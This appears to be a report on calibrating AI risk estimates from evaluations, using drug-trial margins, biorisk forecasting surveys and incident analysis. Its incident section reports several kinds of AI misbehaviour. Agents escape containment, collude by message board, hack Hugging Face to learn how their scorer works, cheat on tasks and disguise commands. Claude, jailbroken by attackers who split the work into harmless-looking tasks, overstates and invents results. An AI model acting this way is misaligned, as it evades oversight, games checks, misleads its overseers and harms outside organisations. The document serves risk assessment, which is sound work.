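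In December 2008, after the rosiglitazone controversy, the FDA put margins into guidance for all new diabetes drugs. Before approval, the upper limit for the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to bring it below 1.3 with a further trial after approval. The reason for having two margins lies in the sample sizes. If the drug truly adds no risk and the two groups are equal in size, the number of events needed for a 90 percent chance of excluding a margin is approximately

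4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

That gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. The number of heart attacks and strokes is what matters here, regardless of how many patients enrol. Moore, Tubert-Bitter and colleagues recommend planning safety studies around the number of events, because event rates are low and seldom known precisely in advance. For comparison, the 2026 laboratory trial with novices had nine full successes.

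By 2020, companies had completed a series of large trials that didn't find the increase in heart attacks the FDA had feared, and some of the drugs even protected the heart. In March 2020, the FDA's draft guidance replaced the fixed margins with minimum requirements for testing, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure and set numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. In Bayesian terms, the record of earlier drugs had lowered the prior probability of heart risk enough that the FDA no longer thought every new drug needed such a large trial.

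AI developers could name a margin before they see the results, such as "we will treat the model as safe for novices only if the trial rules out a twofold increase in success". They could also use a loose margin for a limited release and a strict one for a general release. Choosing the number is harder than it was for the FDA. Heart attacks are common enough to count in both the treatment and control groups, so the FDA could set the margin on the harm itself. Evaluators can't count AI-assisted pandemics that way, so they have to set the margin on a stand-in, such as completing a laboratory task, and then argue about how much harm a doubled success rate would cause. They also couldn't relax the margin merely because five earlier models caused no trouble if the sixth is much more capable.

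### What approval trials missed about rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, shows why testing must continue after approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999, according to *Drug Safety and Vioxx® Controversy*. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. The painkiller study that found a nearly significant increase in risk with naproxen later made that explanation look doubtful.

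The decisive evidence came from a trial in which Merck gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. The rofecoxib group had 46 serious clotting events and the placebo group had 26, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The standard formula for planning such trials requires about 65 events for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of risk, and this trial had 72.

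The published report said that the risk had not differed during the first 18 months. Liu pointed out that the confidence interval for that period extended to 2.15, so the data were consistent with a risk more than twice as high from the start. Merck's researchers had read "no significant difference" as "no difference", five years after the drug's approval and while it was under wide public scrutiny. In 2006 the journal issued a correction that removed the claim about 18 months.

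Pre-approval trials also miss harms for reasons other than having too few patients. Senn notes that the patients in a trial may differ from later patients in some unmeasured way, and that a drug may be highly toxic in combination with another medicine that the trial didn't allow. Similarly, evaluations may miss dangers in a model that is released on its own and later connected to laboratory software or a better hacking toolkit.

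Vioxx was the same molecule when Merck withdrew it in 2004 as when the FDA approved it in 1999, so every additional patient-year added evidence about the same drug. An AI model's abilities grow as people build tools around it, so AI surveillance has to include repeating the capability tests as well as watching for harm. Drug surveillance also depends on harms that occur one patient at a time and end up in hospital records whether or not anyone suspects the drug. In the case of Vioxx, 72 clotting events were enough to act on. For a risk such as an engineered pandemic, a regulator can't wait for even a second event, and the people responsible would be trying to hide what they were doing.

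### Adding more tests to a battery

A regulator who adds tests to avoid missing carcinogens can also get more false positives. Kirkland and colleagues (2005) compared three types of laboratory test for genetic damage with the results of rodent cancer studies for more than 700 chemicals. On its own, the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria, was positive for 59 percent of the carcinogens and negative for 74 percent of the non-carcinogens. When a positive result on any test in a battery counted as positive, the battery caught about 90 percent of the carcinogens. But batteries of three tests were also positive for 75 to 95 percent of the non-carcinogens, depending on the combination.

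A positive Ames test multiplies the odds that a chemical is a rodent carcinogen by about 2.3, and a negative one roughly halves them. If a battery of tests detects 90 percent of carcinogens but also flags 75 percent of other chemicals, a negative result is slightly more informative than a negative Ames test, dividing the odds by 2.5, while a positive result multiplies them by only 1.2. If the battery flags 95 percent of non-carcinogens, it hardly distinguishes them from carcinogens.

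A suite of AI evaluations that flags a model for any positive result will likewise end up flagging almost every model as developers add tests. A developer must then either add safeguards to all of those models or find reasons to dismiss the flags. If it routinely dismisses them, the suite loses the high sensitivity that justified adding the tests.

Kirkland and colleagues could measure all this only because each chemical already had a finished cancer study in rodents. Those studies were imperfect, since results in rodents at the highest tolerable dose are an uncertain guide to the effects on people at ordinary doses. Toxicologists can check how well rodent results match human ones by looking at whether known human carcinogens also cause cancer in rats and mice. AI evaluators have no set of 700 models that they know to be dangerous or harmless. They could start a much smaller set by running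 their cheap tests on every model that goes through an expensive human trial and recording how often the two agree.

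## How far evaluation results have moved experts' risk estimates

Turning a test result into a risk estimate takes judgement. Some researchers have asked experts and forecasters for the probability of a disaster, and how their estimates would change given a particular evaluation result.

### A test score that multiplied the estimate by five

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do if tested in early 2026.

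The median expert's initial risk estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other scenarios had effects of similar size. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study.

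The medians don't show how much the survey's respondents disagreed. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) examined their answers to a more basic question about how likely people with various amounts of training are to succeed at synthesising a virus. Even without the most extreme answers, the estimates spanned several orders of magnitude.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

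Taken literally, the conditional forecast implies that the median expert should have moved to 1.5 percent on hearing this. But the forecast also includes what people infer from the result coming sooner than they expected. Someone who thinks a score is many years away, when asked to suppose that models reach it by early 2026, may imagine that AI has advanced much faster than expected at everything, including practical laboratory help. If models instead reached the score early because the test was easier for them than people had assumed, the score is weaker evidence of danger.

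Experts' risk estimates also depend on safeguards. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent when they supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also supposed that leading models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that major economies legally required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. However, open-weight models now score in the same range as the best closed models on the virology test, so the 0.4 percent estimate doesn't apply to the present situation.

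### What people did after a real trial

Active Site's laboratory trial with novices allowed a more direct check, because the same people could give estimates before and after seeing a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The outcome was slightly broader this time, covering any human-caused outbreak in 2028, explicitly including laboratory accidents, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

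The median forecaster expected 12 percent of novices to complete the three core tasks with only the internet and 27 percent to complete them with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

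Keeping the same estimate was reasonable for anyone who had predicted the result, or who thought most of the risk came from accidents and trained scientists. Raising it was harder to justify from the trial alone, since most people had expected AI to help more than it did. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and three months had passed, so other information may have influenced them.

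The fall in the median is also weak evidence that the trial lowered people's estimates. In a footnote, Parry and colleagues explain that the starting median of 0.3 percent is for the 65 people who answered twice. One of their charts shows 0.2 percent for all 77 people, though their main text gives 0.3 percent for that group too. If the chart is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median as much as the trial did. The counts of how many people raised or lowered their estimates are better evidence.

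Respondents also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median risk estimate was 0.7 percent. If half the novices succeeded, it was 1.3 percent.

### Whether the answers are consistent

| Who answered | Result | Risk before | Risk after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first survey | AI matches the top virology team | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
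| Experts, first survey | Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Experts, first survey | Same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Trial panel | Half of novices succeed in a repeat | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Trial panel | Fivefold uplift in a repeat | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Trial panel | Actual trial result | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7 |

The two panels gave almost the same answer when half of the novices or non-experts succeeded. The trial panel's hypothetical answers also fit a simple model in which 0.2 of the original 0.3 percentage points of risk comes from sources that novices' success doesn't affect, such as accidents and trained attackers, and the other 0.1 is proportional to the share of novices who succeed. In this model, raising that share from 5 to 25 percent raises the risk to 0.7 percent, and raising it to 50 percent raises the risk to 1.2 percent.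 The respondents didn't state this split, but it shows how a fivefold increase in novices' success rate could reasonably only about double the risk.

The answer about the virology test is harder to reconcile with this pattern, in which a risk of 1.5 percent corresponds to about 65 percent of novices succeeding. In the real trial, which used models from around the time AI reached that score on the test, 5.2 percent of novices succeeded. The answer is odd even within the first survey, because a score on a written test raised the median more than supposing that half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. The score matters largely as evidence of abilities like that one, so it should normally move the estimate less than the ability itself.

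One defence is that the score also suggests AI could help trained biologists, who start with a much better chance of success. The gap between 1.25 and 1.5 percent is also small compared with the disagreement among the experts. But neither point explains why the starting median in the second survey was 0.3 percent again. That survey began after August 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute had already published the finding that models had reached the score. If people had updated as the first panel said they would, the median should have been closer to 1.5 percent. The panels were different, some respondents may not have known about the finding, and others may have trusted the safeguards that companies had added. Still, the hypothetical score probably raised people's estimates more than the real one did.

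The trial result could change the estimate less, since it couldn't lower the estimate below the risk without AI. The trial also covered mid-2025 models, while the question was about 2028, so a respondent could accept that those models didn't help novices much and still expect later ones to.

Respondents may nevertheless have reacted too little. The median respondent had expected 27 percent of novices to succeed with AI but had put the risk at only 0.3 percent, while the answers to the hypothetical questions imply a risk of more than 0.7 percent at that success rate. This comparison is rough, because the median answers to different questions may have come from different people, and because 27 percent was only about twice the success rate respondents expected without AI.

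### Turning a trial result into a yearly probability

Righetti, who also worked on the first survey, tries to make such judgements easier to inspect by splitting the risk into parts. His model covers only attacks by one to five people, acting without a terrorist organisation or a state, that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
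2. the share who could synthesise a virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the probability that a release starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five inputs give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the inputs from population data, past terrorist plots, interviews and the first survey.

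He then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise influenza within three months. In the second, a panel appointed by US national security officials rates graduates' AI-assisted attack plans at an average of 7 out of 9. The table shows his main inputs before and after AI passes both tests. The last column is the product of the others.

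| Group | People | Could synthesise the virus | Overcome practical obstacles | Would try, per million per year | Yearly chance of a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.60% → 1.2% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% → 1.0% |

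Added up across the groups, the yearly chance of a release is about 0.8 percent before and 5.7 percent after. Righetti estimates that a release has a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 percent. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, give 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

Several summaries of this work use lower figures. GovAI, the research organisation where Righetti works, gives an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 percent as his conclusion on its web page, but in the full report those are the median estimates of 11 reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters). The reviewers had read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Some of them also disagreed with each other so much that their 90 percent ranges for the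 same input didn't overlap.

### Which inputs matter most

The trial result on its own accounts for about a third of the increase. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, from 1 to 11 percent, the yearly risk goes from 0.16 to about 0.47 percent. Righetti also assumes that an AI this helpful would double the success rate of trained biologists and raise that of people without science degrees tenfold, which brings the risk to 0.69 percent. Finally, he assumes that graduates and people without science degrees would be twice as likely to try, because they would know that AI had improved their chances. This brings the risk to 1.1 percent.

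The 10-point rise that a trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase when it comes first in the calculation. The rest depends on assumptions about people the trial didn't include and about how often anyone would make an attempt. These inputs also amplify one another. Doubling those two groups' willingness to try adds 0.04 percentage points at today's success rates, but 0.45 points once AI has raised those rates.

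Righetti keeps the share of people who overcome practical obstacles at 26 percent, even after taking the rating of attack plans into account. He reasons that if AI makes the laboratory work easier, the people who get through it will be less exceptional, and so worse at everything else. He assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this out.

The least certain input is how many people would attempt epidemic terrorism. Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 per million trained biologists each year, with a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 3. He got these figures by comparing epidemic terrorism with events such as attempts to assassinate US presidents and judging how much rarer it is. No capability evaluation can reduce this uncertainty, but he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to.

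The share of graduates who could synthesise a virus is also very uncertain (0.1 to 4 percent), but trials can help reduce that uncertainty. With the current inputs, trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the estimated risk, because Righetti thinks they are more capable and more likely to try. A trial with novices can therefore lower the estimate only a little, while a finding that AI greatly helps biologists would matter even if novices gained nothing.

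The model can also be used to check the survey answers. If AI multiplied the success rate of everyone except the trained biologists by five and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would roughly double, from 0.16 to 0.33 percent, which is close to the panel's response to a fivefold uplift. With the 1.4-fold improvement that Active Site's researchers estimated from their pooled data, the risk would rise only to 0.18 percent. The agreement with the panel is encouraging, though Righetti based his inputs partly on the first survey.

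Righetti gives wide ranges around these central estimates. His 90 percent range for the yearly risk is 0.02 to 1.4 percent before AI passes the tests and 0.15 to 12.75 percent afterwards. Someone could accept the structure of his model and still put the risk after a positive result no higher than his central estimate of the risk before it.

### From hacking scores to probabilities

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study from SaferAI, cybersecurity experts used results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, to estimate how likely an attacker with AI would be to create working malware. This is one step in a larger model of cybercrime risk. The experts thought the AI models of early 2025 helped slightly, and that one able to solve the whole benchmark would help meaningfully.

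*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends this to more steps by choosing the most relevant benchmark for each. The researchers use Cybench mostly for steps that need cryptography or creative use of tools. For steps that involve exploiting real systems, they use BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and treat the hardest task a model can do as a measure of its overall ability.

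This gives experts a narrower question than "how much more dangerous is this model?", and it shows which step a new score affects. But experts still have to judge how the score changes the probability, and their disagreement about that carries through to the final estimate. In an invented example, the chance of creating working malware is 40 percent without AI, and experts' estimates with AI run from 45 to 90 percent. If nothing else changes, AI multiplies the overall risk by between about 1.1 and 2.25.

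Using the hardest task also assumes that any model able to do one difficult task can do the easier ones, which isn't always true. The estimated probabilities stop rising once models saturate a benchmark.

### The forecasters' record

These surveys are good evidence of how people change their minds, but not of whether they change them by the right amount. Respondents' predictions about the trial can be checked against its known result, but nobody can soon check their epidemic forecasts this way, because a year without an epidemic is by far the most likely outcome whether the risk is 0.3 or 1.5 percent.

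Predicting the trial's result accurately is only weak evidence of being right about risk. The 15 respondents who predicted it best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had a median risk estimate of 0.18 percent before learning the result and 0.10 percent afterwards. But they disagreed widely, with the middle half of their original estimates running from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a more than 70-fold difference. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts is also uncertain, because it comes from one trial and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

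The first panel expected models to take years longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test, and the second panel greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. A high test score therefore probably implies less help for novices than the experts had assumed. This is a good reason to raise a risk estimate by less than the fivefold increase in the first survey when a model does well on such a test.

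It is a weaker reason to expect the gap to last. After seeing the trial results, the median respondent predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The rough calculation from the trial's transcripts suggests that better advice from newer models could already have raised the figure to about 11 percent. If a repeat in 2026 found 11 percent, respondents would have to decide whether to immediately raise their risk estimates. Because they had written down their answers to the hypothetical trials in advance, they would find it harder to explain the result away.

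## What incidents and the absence of attacks add

AI-driven hacking already happens, unlike AI-assisted epidemics, so researchers can compare some evaluation results with real attacks. Two cases are documented in unusual detail. In 2025 a spying group used Anthropic's Claude for hacking, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

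Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it.

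Before disclosing the campaign, Anthropic had argued that models were now useful for hacking, because its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The campaign fits that finding but hardly tests it, since a rate of improvement doesn't imply any particular number of intrusions. During the campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything themselves, whereas the grader in a hacking challenge catches false claims automatically. Test scores may therefore overstate how useful a model is in a real operation.

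The attackers already had the intent, money and skill of a professional group. They got past Claude's safeguards by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests would have been poor evidence that Claude would refuse these disguised ones.

Claude mainly saved the group labour. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spends 10 minutes on each hour of Claude's work could in principle run six intrusions at once. This raises the number of attempts in the calculation that multiplies attempts, success rate and harm. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many organisations the group would have broken into without AI, so the case gives no measure of uplift. Anthropic suggests that less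 experienced groups could now mount such attacks, but this group built its own software to direct Claude, which a novice might not be able to do.

No outside investigator seems to have checked Anthropic's account. SecureWorld's news story *Anthropic* (2025) relies on Anthropic's report and reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

### What tests had shown before the Hugging Face attack

In its documentation for GPT-5.6, published on July 9, 2026, OpenAI placed Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity. It reported that in testing Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", meaning well-defended ones. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software and found promising ones, but never turned them into a complete working attack.

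Outside testers broadly agreed. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges based on current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine in the hardest group. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each success still meant compromising a widely used system. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task Sol could complete, but Sol cheated so often that METR didn't trust any of the resulting figures. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other scores from OpenAI.

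The attack was already under way when OpenAI published these results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a hacking evaluation got onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had found the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

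### How far the attack contradicts the tests

Seven weeks after publishing the negative result for Sol, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal, and nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

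But most of the attackers' work came from an unreleased research model, not Sol. That model was similar to Sol in scale, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It was still being evaluated when it attacked, so it had no published rating for the attack to contradict. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that other agents had worked out, and Hugging Face's systems then blocked its attempts to go further. The incident is only weak evidence that Sol's negative result was wrong.

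It is much stronger evidence that testing agents separately can understate what they can do together. METR found that the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. By working together, they in effect brought out more of their capabilities than the evaluators had planned to elicit.

Testing agents separately can also miss how such behaviour spreads. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. One started the main message board, and hundreds of others then joined. Suppose that 2 agents in 20,000 would start such a board. A test of 500 isolated agents would have a 95 percent chance of including neither. It also would not show how the rest would behave once a board existed.

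The best warning in the earlier tests was the model's cheating, which both METR and AISI had seen and AISI found especially pronounced on an impossible task. The cheating was evidence of the model's tendencies, whereas METR's evaluation and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating were mainly about its capabilities.

Impossible tasks also played a large part in the July attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

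### What else had to go wrong

No human intended the attack. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so preventing harm depended on containment and monitoring. The agents escaped through a shared internal service for installing software, then got into Hugging Face through weaknesses in its security.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. After an alert on June 27, the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

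The incident should raise estimates of the risk from internal testing more than from public products. OpenAI reports that its production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the rate under evaluation conditions. This figure comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than a test designed beforehand.

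### Twenty months without a known biological attack

By April 2025, a model had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the 20 months since, no publicly known mass-casualty biological attack appears to have been attributed to AI help. CSIS's 2026 survey of dangerous capabilities describes AI-driven hacking but no such attack, though it wasn't a systematic search for one.

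This could look like a sign that the high scores were a false alarm, but it is almost no evidence of that. The median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent given such scores. The chance of 20 months without such an epidemic is

- 0.997^(20/12), or 99.5 percent, if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent
- 0.985^(20/12), or 97.5 percent, if it is 1.5 percent

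The likelihood ratio is 0.98. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures would now give the higher one a probability of 49.5 percent. Dividing the odds by ten would take about 190 years without an attack.

Even 0.98 may overstate the evidence. If an attacker needs a year to prepare, only the last 8 of the 20 months count, and the ratio is 0.99. The absence of an epidemic does count against extremely high estimates. If the risk were 50 percent a year, the chance of 20 months without an epidemic would have been only 31 percent.

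A period without incidents is much better evidence about more frequent harms. The table compares two possible rates for an event, the higher always five times the lower, assuming that events occur independently and at a steady rate.

| Events per year, lower and higher claim | Chance of 20 quiet months, lower claim | Chance of 20 quiet months, higher claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 and 0.015 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 0.98 |
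| 0.1 and 0.5 | 85% | 43% | 0.51 |
| 1 and 5 | 19% | 0.02% | 0.001 |

Hacking and fraud are common enough that researchers can look for changes in the number of incidents instead of relying on an absence of attacks. If a country normally had 400 serious intrusions a month, chance would typically move the figure by about 20, so a rise to 500 would stand out. Researchers would still have to show that AI caused the rise, and that companies hadn't just begun reporting more of their intrusions.

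### What published cases leave out

A developer can't report misuse it doesn't see. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, and nobody has a complete view of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only on July 20, a week after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

AI developers also have a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a previously undisclosed attack by OpenAI agents in May 2026 on RubyGems, a service for sharing code. First accounts can be badly incomplete. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had thought only one or two agents were involved.

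Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran.

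Published cases also leave the total amount of misuse unknown. An index kept by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 of the company's codes for threat groups. If Anthropic catches half of such groups, there were about 74 in total, or about 370 if it catches a tenth. A longer list the following year could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

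### Records that would allow a check

Failed attempts are more common than successful attacks, so counting them would provide evidence much sooner. Righetti's inputs imply that about 2.6 people a year would try to start an epidemic before AI passes his two tests, and about 5.2 afterwards, if people who lack the skill are as willing to try as those who have it. Over 20 months, that is 4.4 or 8.7 attempts. If the authorities detected every attempt and counted four, the count would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 5. By contrast, the absence of a successful attack favours his lower risk estimate over the higher one by less than 2 percent.

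In practice the authorities would miss some attempts. They would also need to record whether each attempt involved AI and how far it got, because AI might make attempts more successful without making them more common.

Near misses inside AI companies would be easier to count. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed transcripts it already had from millions of past runs. It found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often during one of the research model's training runs. A routine count of such behaviour per 1,000 runs, along with a record of what staff did about each alert, would have shown the trend before the attack.

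Blocked requests are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. But OpenAI also made the safeguards stricter, so the increase doesn't show that more people are attempting misuse. To judge whether they are, outsiders would need to know the total number of requests, how many users made the blocked ones, and what share of harmful requests the safeguards catch.

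Each incident record should include the model's most recent evaluation results. Researchers could then count how many of the models involved in serious incidents had tested positive beforehand, which would be a rough check on the tests' sensitivity. Specificity would still be hard to estimate, because a dangerous model with good safeguards may cause no incidents and look like a false positive.

No public body appears to collect all of these records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but that leaves out most failed attempts and blocked requests. CSIS recommends that US agencies require incident reporting and audit logs when they buy frontier AI systems. It also says that biology and nuclear security need something comparable to GOLD EAGLE, a new cybersecurity clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws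 with AI. To help evaluators as well as defenders, a clearinghouse for flaws would also need to count the people and agents that tried to exploit them.
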